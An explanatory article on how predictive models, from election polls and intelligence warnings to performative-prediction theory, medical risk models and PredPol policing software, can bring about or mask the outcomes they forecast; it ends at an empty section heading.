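# How predictive models in security settings can create the threats they forecast

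## How a forecast can bring about what it predicts

A forecast about people can change its own outcome, because people hear it and act on it. Suppose a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank runs out of cash and closes. The rumour is a self-fulfilling forecast, meaning one that brings about the outcome it predicts. A self-defeating forecast prevents the outcome it predicts. For example, a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, so drivers switch to it and the road fills up. Machine learning researchers use the term performative prediction for any prediction that changes the outcome it is about because people act on it.

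Police send patrols where a model predicts crime, lenders charge more to people whose scores indicate a high risk of default, and states put forces on alert when their intelligence services forecast an attack. These responses are meant to reduce the harm and may do so, but they may also make it more likely. The people in charge often cannot tell when this has happened, because a forecast that came true looks the same whether or not it helped cause the outcome.

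### Origins of the idea

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. He argued that any forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. He thought predictions about society at large had the same problem.

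The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" came twenty years later, from sociology. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an invented bank in 1932 that was solvent until a rumour of insolvency caused a run that made it insolvent. Merton defined such a prophecy as an initially false belief that evokes behaviour which makes it true. The prophet then cites events as proof of having been right all along, and Merton called the result a "reign of error". He applied the idea mainly to race. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions as supposed strikebreakers, and the excluded workers, shut out of most other jobs, took the ones that employers offered during strikes. Once unions in an industry admitted them, the strikebreaking virtually disappeared. Merton also applied the idea to war. Two governments become convinced that war is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive"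 moves with "defensive" ones, and the growing stockpiles help to produce the war. This process is similar to what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe.

Merton hoped that institutions, rather than education or good will, would break such circles. His evidence was deposit insurance. An average of 2,276 American banks a year suspended operations in the years around the 1929 crash, but the average fell to 28 in the twelve years after the federal government began to insure deposits. Other banking laws were introduced at the same time, so the drop cannot be attributed to insurance alone.

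The bank run is a weaker example than its fame suggests. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviewed the statistical work on American bank runs and found clear evidence that they forced sound banks to suspend withdrawals temporarily, but little evidence that they often caused solvent banks to fail. Even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting for the parable, the banks that failed already differed from the survivors before the panic. Many of the depositors who ran were probably right about their bank. Biggs therefore separates whether a belief can fulfil itself from how often this happens outside experiments, since answering the first question does little to answer the second.

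### A poll that stays accurate after publication

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon published formal replies to Morgenstern's pessimism. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because the forecaster keeps them quiet. They asked whether a public prediction could alter events and still come true.

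Simon worked with election polls. Voters who see a poll may shift toward the leading party or toward the trailing one, which Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues call the bandwagon effect and the underdog effect in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*. In an invented example, a candidate would win 62 per cent of the vote if nobody published a poll. Voters favour the underdog, so the candidate loses half a point for every point by which a published poll puts them above 50, and gains half a point for every point below. If a pollster publishes the figure of 62, the forecast will be wrong, because the candidate will lose six points and get 56. The pollster can predict the result correctly by publishing 58, which is eight points above 50 and so reduces the candidate's vote by four points, from 62 to 58.

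On a graph with the published poll figure on the horizontal axis and the resulting vote on the vertical axis, the voters' reaction is a line that falls from 87 at the left edge to 37 at the right. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks every point where poll and vote agree, and the line crosses it at 58. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the general result by pointing out that nobody can draw from the left edge of the square to the right edge without touching the diagonal, unless the pencil leaves the paper or the square. So an accurate public forecast exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps as the forecast moves. In machine learning, the counterpart to the crossing point is a performatively stable model, which remains the best fit to the data its own use produces.

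An accurate forecast of this sort can still have a large effect. Suppose the same voters had instead moved toward the leading candidate, adding half a point to the candidate's share for every point the poll showed above 50. The accurate poll would then have been 74, and publishing it would have raised the candidate's share by 12 points.

The proof also gives the forecaster little practical help. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that finding the crossing point requires knowing exactly how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. If half of the underdog voters in the example distrusted the pollster, and the group therefore reacted half as strongly, the correct figure would move from 58 to 59.6. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in markets under uncertainty, a statistically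 correct public prediction may not exist at all unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version in principle.

The guarantee can fail for a yes-or-no forecast of war. A government might intend to attack a neighbour unless the neighbour prepares. A public forecast of war would then lead the neighbour to prepare, and the government would call off the attack. A forecast of peace would leave the neighbour unprepared, and the government would attack. Neither forecast can be correct, because each leads to the opposite outcome.

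### Why a true forecast can still be at fault

In *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens (2023) argue that accuracy, the usual standard for judging forecasters, does not work for self-fulfilling forecasts. They begin by dividing the process into four elements. Their running example is a school experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published in 1968. The researchers told teachers that a test had identified certain children who were about to "bloom", but they had chosen the children, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later, those children had gained more in IQ than the rest.

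For a forecast to bring about what it predicts, somebody must first treat it as credible. The predictor's reputation, or the lack of any other forecast, may be enough even without evidence. Somebody must then act on the forecast, as a teacher does by setting harder exercises for pupils expected to do well. The thing predicted must be sensitive to that action, and the predicted outcome must happen because of it. The effect in schools is real but modest. In a pooled analysis of school experiments that Biggs cites, 63 per cent of the children expected to do well scored above the median of the others under the most favourable conditions. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

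King and Mertens drop Merton's requirement that the belief be false at the start. A teacher's forecast that a pupil will succeed fulfils itself if it leads the teacher to give the pupil extra attention and that attention produces the success, even if the pupil might have found some other motivation and succeeded anyway. King and Mertens compare this to someone carelessly starting a forest fire with a bonfire shortly before lightning would have started one.

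The typical fault behind such forecasts is that people treat something as fixed when their own work influences it. This is called a process mistake. It leaves nobody answerable, because the analyst only made a prediction and the manager only relied on it. The mistake is hard to catch because the forecast comes true, so no one sees an error.

In one illustration, two police captains receive daily predictions of crime hotspots from the same software. Nobody knows that a bug has made the predictions essentially random. Captain Deployment sends extra officers to each predicted hotspot. More officers record more crime, so at the end of the month the figures broadly match the predictions and she is satisfied. Captain Rotation uses the predictions only to share out the hard shifts, without changing how heavily her officers patrol any area. Her figures do not match the predictions, so she looks for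 the fault. Captain Deployment could not have found the bug by checking the predictions against her crime figures, because her extra patrols had made the two match.

A control group, in which nobody acts on the forecasts, would have exposed the bug. King and Mertens acknowledge that organisations often need to use predictions before anyone can run such a study. It is even harder to run one on forecasts of attacks, because no government will ignore a random half of its warnings.

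### Behaviour, records and false alarms

Nobody in Captain Deployment's precinct committed an extra crime. King and Mertens illustrate the difference with a second classroom case, in which a teacher who expects a pupil to do well teaches the same lessons but marks the exam more generously. The pupil's score rises, although he or she has learned no more than before.

Forecasts of threats can produce two kinds of feedback. In behavioural feedback, the forecast leads to actions that change how the people or states it concerns behave. In measurement feedback, the forecast changes where people look, so more of the threat is recorded even though behaviour is unchanged. King and Mertens count both as self-fulfilling. Biggs counts only behavioural feedback, since by his definition the predicted thing must actually come about, not just appear to. His stricter usage suits questions of security better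 because measurement feedback does not create the forecast danger, though it can do serious harm, for instance by concentrating arrests in one neighbourhood.

A false alarm is a warning of something that is not happening when the warning is given, whether or not anyone acts on it. Feedback concerns what follows the warning, so a false alarm can become a real threat if the response provokes it. The rumour about Merton's bank began as a false alarm and would have remained one if the depositors had ignored it. For any forecast of a threat, one can ask whether it changed behaviour, changed only what people recorded, or was merely a false alarm.

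To test whether a belief brought about an outcome, Biggs asks whether the outcome would change if the belief changed and everything else stayed the same. Random assignment is the cleanest way to find out. Where experiments are impossible, researchers can follow cases over time, for example by checking whether a teacher's expectations in the autumn predict summer results after controlling for the previous year's results. Economic historians have used a rougher method on bank failures. They check whether a bank's earlier finances and outside shocks already explain its failure, and consider the run as a possible cause only of what these leave unexplained. Many other causes may also contribute to that unexplained part.

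To distinguish behavioural feedback from measurement feedback, researchers need data that do not depend on the people who act on the forecast. If arrests rise where police patrol more heavily, but residents report no more burglaries in an independent survey, the patrols have probably changed only how much crime is recorded.

Conflicts between states are few and unlike one another, so statistics help less. Biggs uses the term "reactive conflict" for cases in which one side attacks because it believes the other is aggressive, and the other then fights back. His example is police who charge an unruly crowd that would have dispersed peacefully if left alone. To show that a warning led to conflict between governments in this way, a historian needs evidence from the suspected side about what it planned before the warning and whether it changed those plans because of the response. If it planned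 no attack and its plans stayed the same, the warning was only a false alarm.

People can have good reason to act on weak warnings. A depositor who withdraws money from a sound bank loses little, but one who leaves it in a failing bank may lose everything, so Biggs considers it rational to run at the first rumour. Officials who fear a surprise attack face a similar imbalance in what they stand to lose.

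### Warning of an attack

Strategic warning is notice that an adversary may be preparing hostile action, given early enough to respond. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) contrasts it with tactical warning, which concerns the time, target and method of a particular attack. Analysts work from indicators, observable signs such as troop movements or a raised alert level that they treat as evidence of preparation. They can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing an attack, so that it comes without an effective warning. Making the system more sensitive reduces misses but produces more false alarms, which dull the response to the next warning. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* lists this "cry-wolf syndrome" among the hazards of the work. This happened in early 2022, when, according to Ikani, the French and German governments doubted accurate American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine, partly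 because they remembered the intelligence failure over Iraq.

Indicators rarely establish whether an attack is coming. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes military planners who argued for more than 90 minutes about what would count as an unambiguous sign of war and disagreed more at the end than at the start. Waiting does not reliably help, because the last days before an attack often bring fewer indications, and sometimes an apparent lull, according to *Strategic Warning*, a text on the CIA's website.

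Intelligence services can fail to anticipate an attack even when they have abundant evidence of it. *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz, 2024) cites reports that Israeli intelligence had a Hamas invasion plan at least a year before the attack of 7 October 2023, and that officers dismissed it as beyond Hamas's abilities.

Michael Handel, a scholar of intelligence and surprise attack, described a different difficulty that arises when a warning works, which he called the paradox of the self-negating prophecy. Analysts warn of an attack, the government prepares, and the adversary sees the preparations and gives up. The warning then looks mistaken and the preparations wasteful. Ikani quotes a similar point from a 1994 work on warning by McCarthy: "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms". The absence of an attack therefore does not by itself show whether the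 danger was imaginary or the response removed it.

An attack that follows an alert is just as hard to interpret, because the alert may have helped provoke it. Israel's leaders received warnings before the Yom Kippur War in 1973 but hesitated to mobilise, Ikani notes, partly because of the cost to the economy and partly because mobilising might itself encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. Egypt and Syria attacked anyway, while Israel was still largely unmobilised.

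## The mathematics of predictions that change their target

Simon's pollster had to find one number that would still be right after publication. A machine learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, place or event, and people respond to each one separately. A lender raises one applicant's interest rate, for example, or a police force patrols one block more often. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which gave the field its name, extended Simon's problem to such models.

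### The framework

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, written together as θ. Analysts choose θ by fitting the formula to past cases. Each case z consists of features x, such as a person's age and income, and an outcome y, such as whether they repaid a loan. A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures the model's error on one case. With squared error, a prediction of 70 per cent for an event that then happens gives a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. In ordinary theory, the cases come from a fixed distribution, meaning that the frequency of each combination of features and outcome does not change. The best model is the one with the lowest average loss over that distribution.

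Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. Their distribution map gives, for each θ, the distribution D(θ) that the world produces once that model is in use. They judge a model by its performative risk, its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θ)

Here E stands for the average. The parameters appear twice in the formula because they determine both the predictions and the data against which the analyst scores them. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all:

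θ(optimal) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θ)

For a performatively stable model, the counterpart of Simon's accurate poll, the condition is

θ(stable) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θ(stable))

The last formula keeps the data fixed while θ varies, so it compares all models on the data that arise under the stable model, rather than on the data each would produce. This makes stability easy to check. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe collecting data under current conditions, fitting a new model, and seeing whether it performs better than the one in use. Optimality is much harder to establish, because current data are generally not enough to determine how well another model would do after its use had changed the world.

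Retraining means fitting the model again on the data gathered since the last version went into use:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θ(t))

A stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the basic version of the framework assumes the world responds to each model as if it were the first one anybody had used. This simplification matters for security because a rival government that has lived through several alerts may respond differently to the next.

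The framework also does not separate behavioural feedback from measurement feedback. D(θ) describes the cases in the data, so it shifts the same way whether people commit more offences or the police record more of them.

### A worked example

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same arithmetic can describe a population in which a model flags half the people as dangerous. Suppose that, with no model in use, 60 per cent of the flagged group and 40 per cent of the others would commit an offence. The model predicts a rate of 0.5 + θ for the flagged group and 0.5 − θ for the rest. Being flagged makes people more likely to offend, perhaps because it costs them jobs, so the real rate in the flagged group is

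0.5 + μ + εθ

Here, μ = 0.1 is the difference that exists without any prediction, and ε = 0.3 is the strength of the feedback. The other group's rate is 0.5 − μ − εθ.

An analyst who ignores feedback fits the old data and gets θ = 0.1, which predicts 60 per cent for the flagged group. Once the model is in use, the group's real rate rises to 63 per cent. The analyst retrains and gets θ = 0.13, and the rate rises to 63.9 per cent. Each round follows the rule

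θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t)

and leaves 30 per cent of the remaining distance to the stable point, which is μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.143. There the model predicts 64.3 per cent and the real rate is 64.3 per cent. An auditor who compared the two figures would find no error, although the model itself caused 4.3 points of that rate.

The stable model still does not have the lowest performative risk. For squared error, the risk in this example works out as

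PR(θ) = 0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ² = 0.25 − 0.2θ + 0.4θ²

which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. This optimal model predicts 75 per cent for the flagged group, whose real rate is then 67.5 per cent.

| Model | θ | Predicted rate, flagged group | Real rate, flagged group | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.100 | 60.0% | 63.0% | 0.2340 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
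| Optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

The optimal model exaggerates the danger by 7.5 points and still has the smallest error. Squared error is the sum of the squared gap between the predicted and real rates and the unpredictability of the outcome. The squared gap is zero for the stable model and 0.0056 for the optimal one. Unpredictability is greatest when an event's rate is 50 per cent and shrinks as the rate approaches 0 or 100 per cent. The optimal model's exaggeration pushes the flagged group's rate up and the other group's down to 32.5 per cent, which cuts unpredictability from 0.2296 to 0.2194. This reduction is larger than the 0.0056 added by the gap, so a model can lower its error by making outcomes more extreme.

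Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of reducing performative risk learning and steering. Learning means fitting the present data better. Steering means moving the data to where prediction is easier. If φ is the model now in use, the risk of switching to θ splits into

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

where Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of θ on the data that φ produces. The first term measures learning and the bracket measures steering. In the example, suppose that the stable model is in use and the analyst considers the optimal one. On present data its error would be 0.2411, worse than the stable model's 0.2296. Steering then takes off 0.0161 and brings the error down to 0.2250.

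Retraining performs only the first of these operations, since it always fits the model to the data at hand. It still changes the world, as the rise from 60 to 64.3 per cent shows, but it does not search for models that change the world in ways that make them more accurate. A developer who tried several models in the field and kept the most accurate one would be doing such a search, even if unintentionally.

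### When retraining settles down

In the example, each round of retraining changed the model less than the previous round did. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the feedback is weak enough, and they define "weak enough" using three constants.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model changes. The earth mover's distance measures the change in the data as the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if each were a heap of earth. If two models differ by d, the data distributions they produce may differ by at most εd.

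The smoothness constant, β, limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with the parameters. The third constant, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A loss with γ above zero is strongly convex, meaning that it rises from its minimum at least as steeply as a quadratic bowl with curvature γ, so the minimum is unique and well marked.

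If ε is smaller than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. After k rounds, the distance to that point is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the starting distance. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so the distance is multiplied by ε, or 0.3, in each round.

The proof compares two models that differ by d. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd at any point. Retraining moves each model to the minimum of the average loss on its own data. At the second model's new minimum, the slope on its own data is zero, so the slope on the first model's data is at most βεd. The first model's loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, so at a distance r from its own new minimum the slope is at least γr. If r is the distance between the two retrained models, then γr is at most βεd, and r is at most (εβ/γ)d. When εβ/γ is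 below one, retraining is what mathematicians call a contraction. It always brings any two models closer together, and repeated rounds move every starting model towards the same point.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the guarantee no longer holds if any one of its conditions is dropped. If the loss is convex but has no minimum curvature, retraining can jump back and forth forever, no matter how weak the feedback is. The same can happen if the slope of the loss changes abruptly with the data, or if ε reaches γ/β.

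If a small change in the model can make the data jump, a stable point may not exist. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is one half or more and 1 if it is lower. The forecast of war works the same way when it prompts the neighbour to prepare and so prevents the attack. A forecaster who retrains on the latest outcome predicts 1, then 0, then 1 again, and is wrong every time.

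A further theorem limits how far apart stable and optimal models can be:

distance between θ(optimal) and θ(stable) ≤ 2Lε/γ

L is the most that the loss on a case can change when the case changes by one unit. Retraining therefore ends near the best model when feedback is weak and the loss is sharply curved. But the guarantee can be loose. In the coin example, with θ between 0 and 1, the guaranteed limit on the gap is 0.6, while the actual gap is 0.107.

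### Stable models that predict badly

The bound can also be so loose that it carries no information. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a problem in which retraining converges to the worst model available. In its simplest form, θ is a single number between −1 and 1, and using the model makes every case equal to εθ. The loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², which gives

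PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

If β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, the feedback is below the threshold of γ/β = 1, so retraining converges. Each round multiplies θ by 0.75, so a model that starts at 1 moves to 0.75, then 0.56, and approaches 0. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is lowest at 1 and highest at 0. Retraining therefore moves the analyst from the best possible model towards the worst, even though each new version fits the latest data better than the one it replaced.

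Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, in which people hear their opinions confirmed and never learn how those opinions would fare elsewhere. They also found that the performative risk is bowl-shaped if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining, and if data from a model midway between two others never gives a higher loss than a mixture of data from those two. An analyst can then find the optimum by making small changes to the model and keeping those that lower the risk, though this requires putting the trial models into use.

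Their loss function is abstract, and few forecasters would choose it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, reached a similar conclusion using ordinary squared error and forecasts that pass very demanding accuracy tests.

The tests build on calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, among events given a 30 per cent chance, about 30 per cent happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Multicalibration requires the same within many subgroups. Formally, the average of c(x, p)(y − p) must be close to zero for every test c in a chosen collection, where x is the information about a case, p is the forecast and y is the outcome. If the collection contains only the constant test c = 1, this is Simon's requirement that the forecast match the outcome on average. If the collection is rich enough, nobody who applies its tests can tell the real outcomes from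 outcomes simulated with the forecaster's probabilities.

Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always achieve this efficiently when predictions influence outcomes but not features, even if people's reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes, though the forecasts may need some randomness. Morgenstern's pessimism about public forecasts was therefore mistaken in this setting. Unlike Simon's method, Perdomo's doesn't require analysts to know in advance how people will react.

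Such forecasts can nevertheless be nearly worthless. In Perdomo's example, people respond to a forecast of p in such a way that the event happens with probability p + 0.01 when p is at most one half, and p − 0.01 when it is higher. A forecaster who picks at random between 50 per cent and a figure just above it passes every test that varies smoothly with the forecast. Yet the average squared error is about 0.25, the highest of any forecast in this example, and the forecasts do not help distinguish cases in which the event happens from those in which it does not. Always predicting 0, or always predicting 1, would give an error of only 0.01.

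If the event is an attack, those last two forecasts have very different consequences. An attack occurs 1 per cent of the time after a forecast of 0 and 99 per cent of the time after a forecast of 1, yet both forecasts have the same expected squared error. Perdomo notes that one can choose a loss function that favours particular outcomes instead of accuracy, which would distinguish the two. Somebody then has to decide which outcomes the system should favour, because a measure of accuracy cannot determine that.

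### Strong feedback and several forecasters

Retraining is guaranteed to reach a stable model below the threshold of γ/β. Above it, a stable model still exists if the range of models is limited, the loss is convex and the data shift without jumps, but it may be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that just past the threshold, finding a stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. No efficient method for that problem is known, and computer scientists doubt that one exists.

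*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this obstacle by giving up the search for a single model. It considers online learning algorithms, which update a model after every new case. Such an algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average regret per case shrinks towards zero. Many common methods meet this condition, including some forms of gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps in the direction that reduces the loss.

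An analyst can run any such algorithm for T rounds and then make each prediction with one of the T resulting models, picked at random. Farina and Perdomo proved that this mixture is stable up to an error equal to the regret divided by T, without assuming anything about how people respond to the predictions.

Low regret means that no single model would have done much better on the cases that occurred. Those cases came from the distributions that the successive models produced, and the chance differences between the cases and their distributions average out. So no single model would do much better than the mixture on the mixture's own data, which is the definition of stability.

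The old conditions excluded many realistic systems. Farina and Perdomo cite schools in Wisconsin that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. A tiny change in a prediction can move a pupil across the cutoff and abruptly change the outcome, and therefore the data. Alert levels and police watch lists often use cutoffs too.

The self-defeating war forecast illustrates the new guarantee. If the forecaster fits each new forecast to the whole record instead of only the latest outcome, and the record begins with one attack, the forecasts run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one half. Attacks come in about half the rounds, so the forecasts are right on average and the mixture is stable. Yet any constant forecast of one half or more would have prevented every attack, even though a forecaster who always predicted war with certainty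 would have been wrong every time.

The result extends to several forecasters whose models all affect the same data, such as competing lenders or two states that each try to predict the other. An earlier theorem by Narang and colleagues, which Farina and Perdomo cite, guaranteed that simultaneous retraining would converge if the squares of the forecasters' ratios εβ/γ added up to less than one. Two forecasters with ratios of 0.75 would each converge alone, but the squares of their ratios add up to 1.125, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they converge together. With ratios of 0.3, the guarantee holds for at most eleven forecasters.

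Farina and Perdomo dropped this condition as well. If every forecaster uses a no-regret algorithm, the record of their joint choices is stable, meaning that none of them could have done much better by switching to a single fixed model while the data stayed the same. They proved a similar result for data that depend on every model used so far.

They regard their theorem as an explanation of why common learning methods do not lead to runaway feedback. It rules out one kind of runaway, in which analysts keep finding that a different model would have served them better, but it does not limit the harm once the system is stable. Two states could each hold accurate, stable forecasts of the other's hostility while those forecasts help sustain the hostility. The guarantee also concerns averages over many rounds, and forecasters of war have few rounds to learn from.

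Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asked what retraining converges to when the feedback is strong. He assumes that the average outcome is the sum of a stable signal, which does not depend on the model, and a multiple of the model's own prediction. The coin example has this form, with μ as the signal and ε as the multiple. If the multiple were 1.2, the successive models would be 0.1, 0.22, 0.364 and upwards without limit. (The outcome would then have to be something like a count of incidents, since a probability cannot exceed one.)

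Hardt's remedy is regularisation, which penalises large predictions. A penalty of strength δ divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. For δ = 1, the multiple falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and retraining converges to 0.125. The signal determines the sign of that number, but its size depends on the penalty. Under these assumptions, retraining correctly ranks people by risk even when the model's own influence is far larger than the signal, but it does not recover how risky anyone is.

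The ranking is reliable only if feedback affects everyone equally. When feedback is unequal, Hardt's formula gives the stable prediction as the signal divided by one minus the local feedback multiple. Suppose one district has a signal of 0.1 and a feedback multiple of 0.3, and another has a signal of 0.08 and a multiple of 0.6. Without a penalty, their stable predictions are 0.143 and 0.2, so the safer district ranks as more dangerous.

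Hardt also showed that an analyst can calculate the strength of the feedback from three successive models. In the coin example, the models are 0.1, 0.13 and 0.139. The second change, 0.009, is 0.3 times the first, 0.03, and this ratio equals ε. The calculation assumes that data is plentiful and that nothing else is changing. Where those assumptions fail, the analyst needs an experiment to estimate the feedback.

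### Accurate models that do harm

All these results use error as the measure of a model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) instead examines whether people are better off once doctors use the model. It studies the common case in which a hospital starts basing treatment on a model's predictions and then checks whether they are still accurate.

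One hypothetical example rests on realistic medical assumptions. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. It builds a model that uses a tumour's growth rate to predict whether the patient will survive six months, and it reserves treatment for the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the patients who gain little and turns away those who would have benefited.

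Suppose that when the hospital treated everyone, 60 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 per cent of those with fast-growing ones survived six months, and that under the new policy the first figure stays at 60 per cent while the second falls to 20. The AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counted as half. If the two groups are equally large, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model looks more accurate because the patients it predicted would die no longer get treatment, so more of them die.

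Conversely, a model's AUC can fall because doctors give extra treatment to the patients it rates as high risk. If the treatment works, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw it, even though it had helped save lives. Handel's paradox is similar, in that a successful warning looks like a false alarm.

Interpreting a change in AUC therefore requires knowing the earlier treatment policy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed this for a simple setting with two groups of patients, where previously either everyone or no one was treated. Suppose a model predicts a bad outcome and the high-risk group is treated. If nobody was treated before, a rise in AUC means that acting on the model did harm, and a fall means that it helped. If everybody was treated before, the reverse is true, because the change affects the low-risk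 group, which loses the treatment. In simulations with plausible treatment effects, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Real cases with many features and mixed earlier policies will be harder to interpret.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in the same setting, a model can be calibrated both on the old data and after it comes into use only if it makes no difference to outcomes, either because doctors treat everyone as before or because they change the treatment only where the change has no effect. In the coin example, the first model matches the old rate of 60 per cent but not the new one of 63, and the stable model matches the rate of 64.3 per cent that its use produces but not the old one. Good calibration on new data therefore does not show that a model is harmless, and a loss of calibration may be a sign that it is working.

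Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European medicines regulators' guidance on monitoring such models centres on predictive performance. They recommend tracking changes in treatment and patient outcomes instead, and preferably running a trial that gives the model to a randomly chosen group of doctors and not to others. Such a trial requires the outcome to be recorded the same way in both groups. Deaths in a hospital meet this condition, because they are counted whether or not a doctor consulted the model. Recorded crime does not, as Captain Deployment's precinct shows, so even a randomised trial could confuse a change in behaviour with a change in what officers saw.

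## Predictive policing of places: Oakland and Los Angeles

The software that misled Captain Deployment was fictional, but police have used real systems of the same kind. The best documented is PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed and released in 2011. It was renamed Geolitica in 2021. It forecast only where crime would happen, unlike the lists of dangerous individuals that some police forces compiled. Its founders published the algorithm, so critics could run it on their own data.

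### From crime reports to patrol boxes

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the version that the Los Angeles police tested. The software divided each police division into 150-metre squares, about the size of a city block. It took the date, time, type and address of each new crime report from the police database. At 4 a.m. it refitted its model to the previous 365 days of reports and scored every square. Officers received a map of the 20 highest-scoring squares at roll call and were told to "get in the box" whenever they had time between calls.

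The score is the expected rate of crime in square n at time t:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μₙ, is the square's background rate, which is high if the square had many crimes over the year. The sum adds a temporary risk for each past crime in the square, where tᵢ is the time of the crime. Seismologists use the same formula for aftershocks, and it suits burglary because burglars often return to the same area. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how fast the extra risk fades. If θ were 0.2 and ω were 0.1 per day, a burglary would add 0.02 crimes a day to the square's score at first, and about half that a week later.

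The map changed slowly. In one Los Angeles division, 97 per cent of the squares on a given day's map appeared again the next day, and 62 per cent were still there after thirty days.

The formula uses only recorded incidents. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) therefore describes PredPol as predicting where police will learn of crime, which may differ from where crime happens. The paper distinguishes reported incidents, which police hear about from residents, from discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol. Discovered incidents depend directly on where the last forecast sent the officers.

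### Drug records in Oakland

Drug offences are an extreme case because they seldom have a victim who calls the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, used drug offences to test what PredPol's algorithm would do with skewed records. To measure drug crime without police records, they built a synthetic population matching the demographics of Oakland, California, and used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

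Drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and poor. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. Estimated drug use, however, was spread fairly evenly and varied mainly with population density.

Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each square. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The algorithm reproduced a pattern already in the records. Feedback played no part in this result, because the simulated forecasts did not yet affect the records.

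In a second simulation, they increased the number of crimes observed in each flagged square by 20 per cent and fed the additions into the next day's data. The gap between the predicted crime rates of flagged and unflagged squares grew wider than it had without the additions. The simulation shows how the algorithm responds to extra observed crimes, but the 20 per cent was an assumption, and nobody measured whether patrols in Oakland would have found them.

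One objection is that the survey estimates place drug users at home, though they may buy or use drugs elsewhere. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 per cent of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the second simulation doesn't depend on the estimates. Even if the police began with a representative sample of crime, recording extra crimes in the flagged squares would make the data unrepresentative.

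### Two districts and an urn

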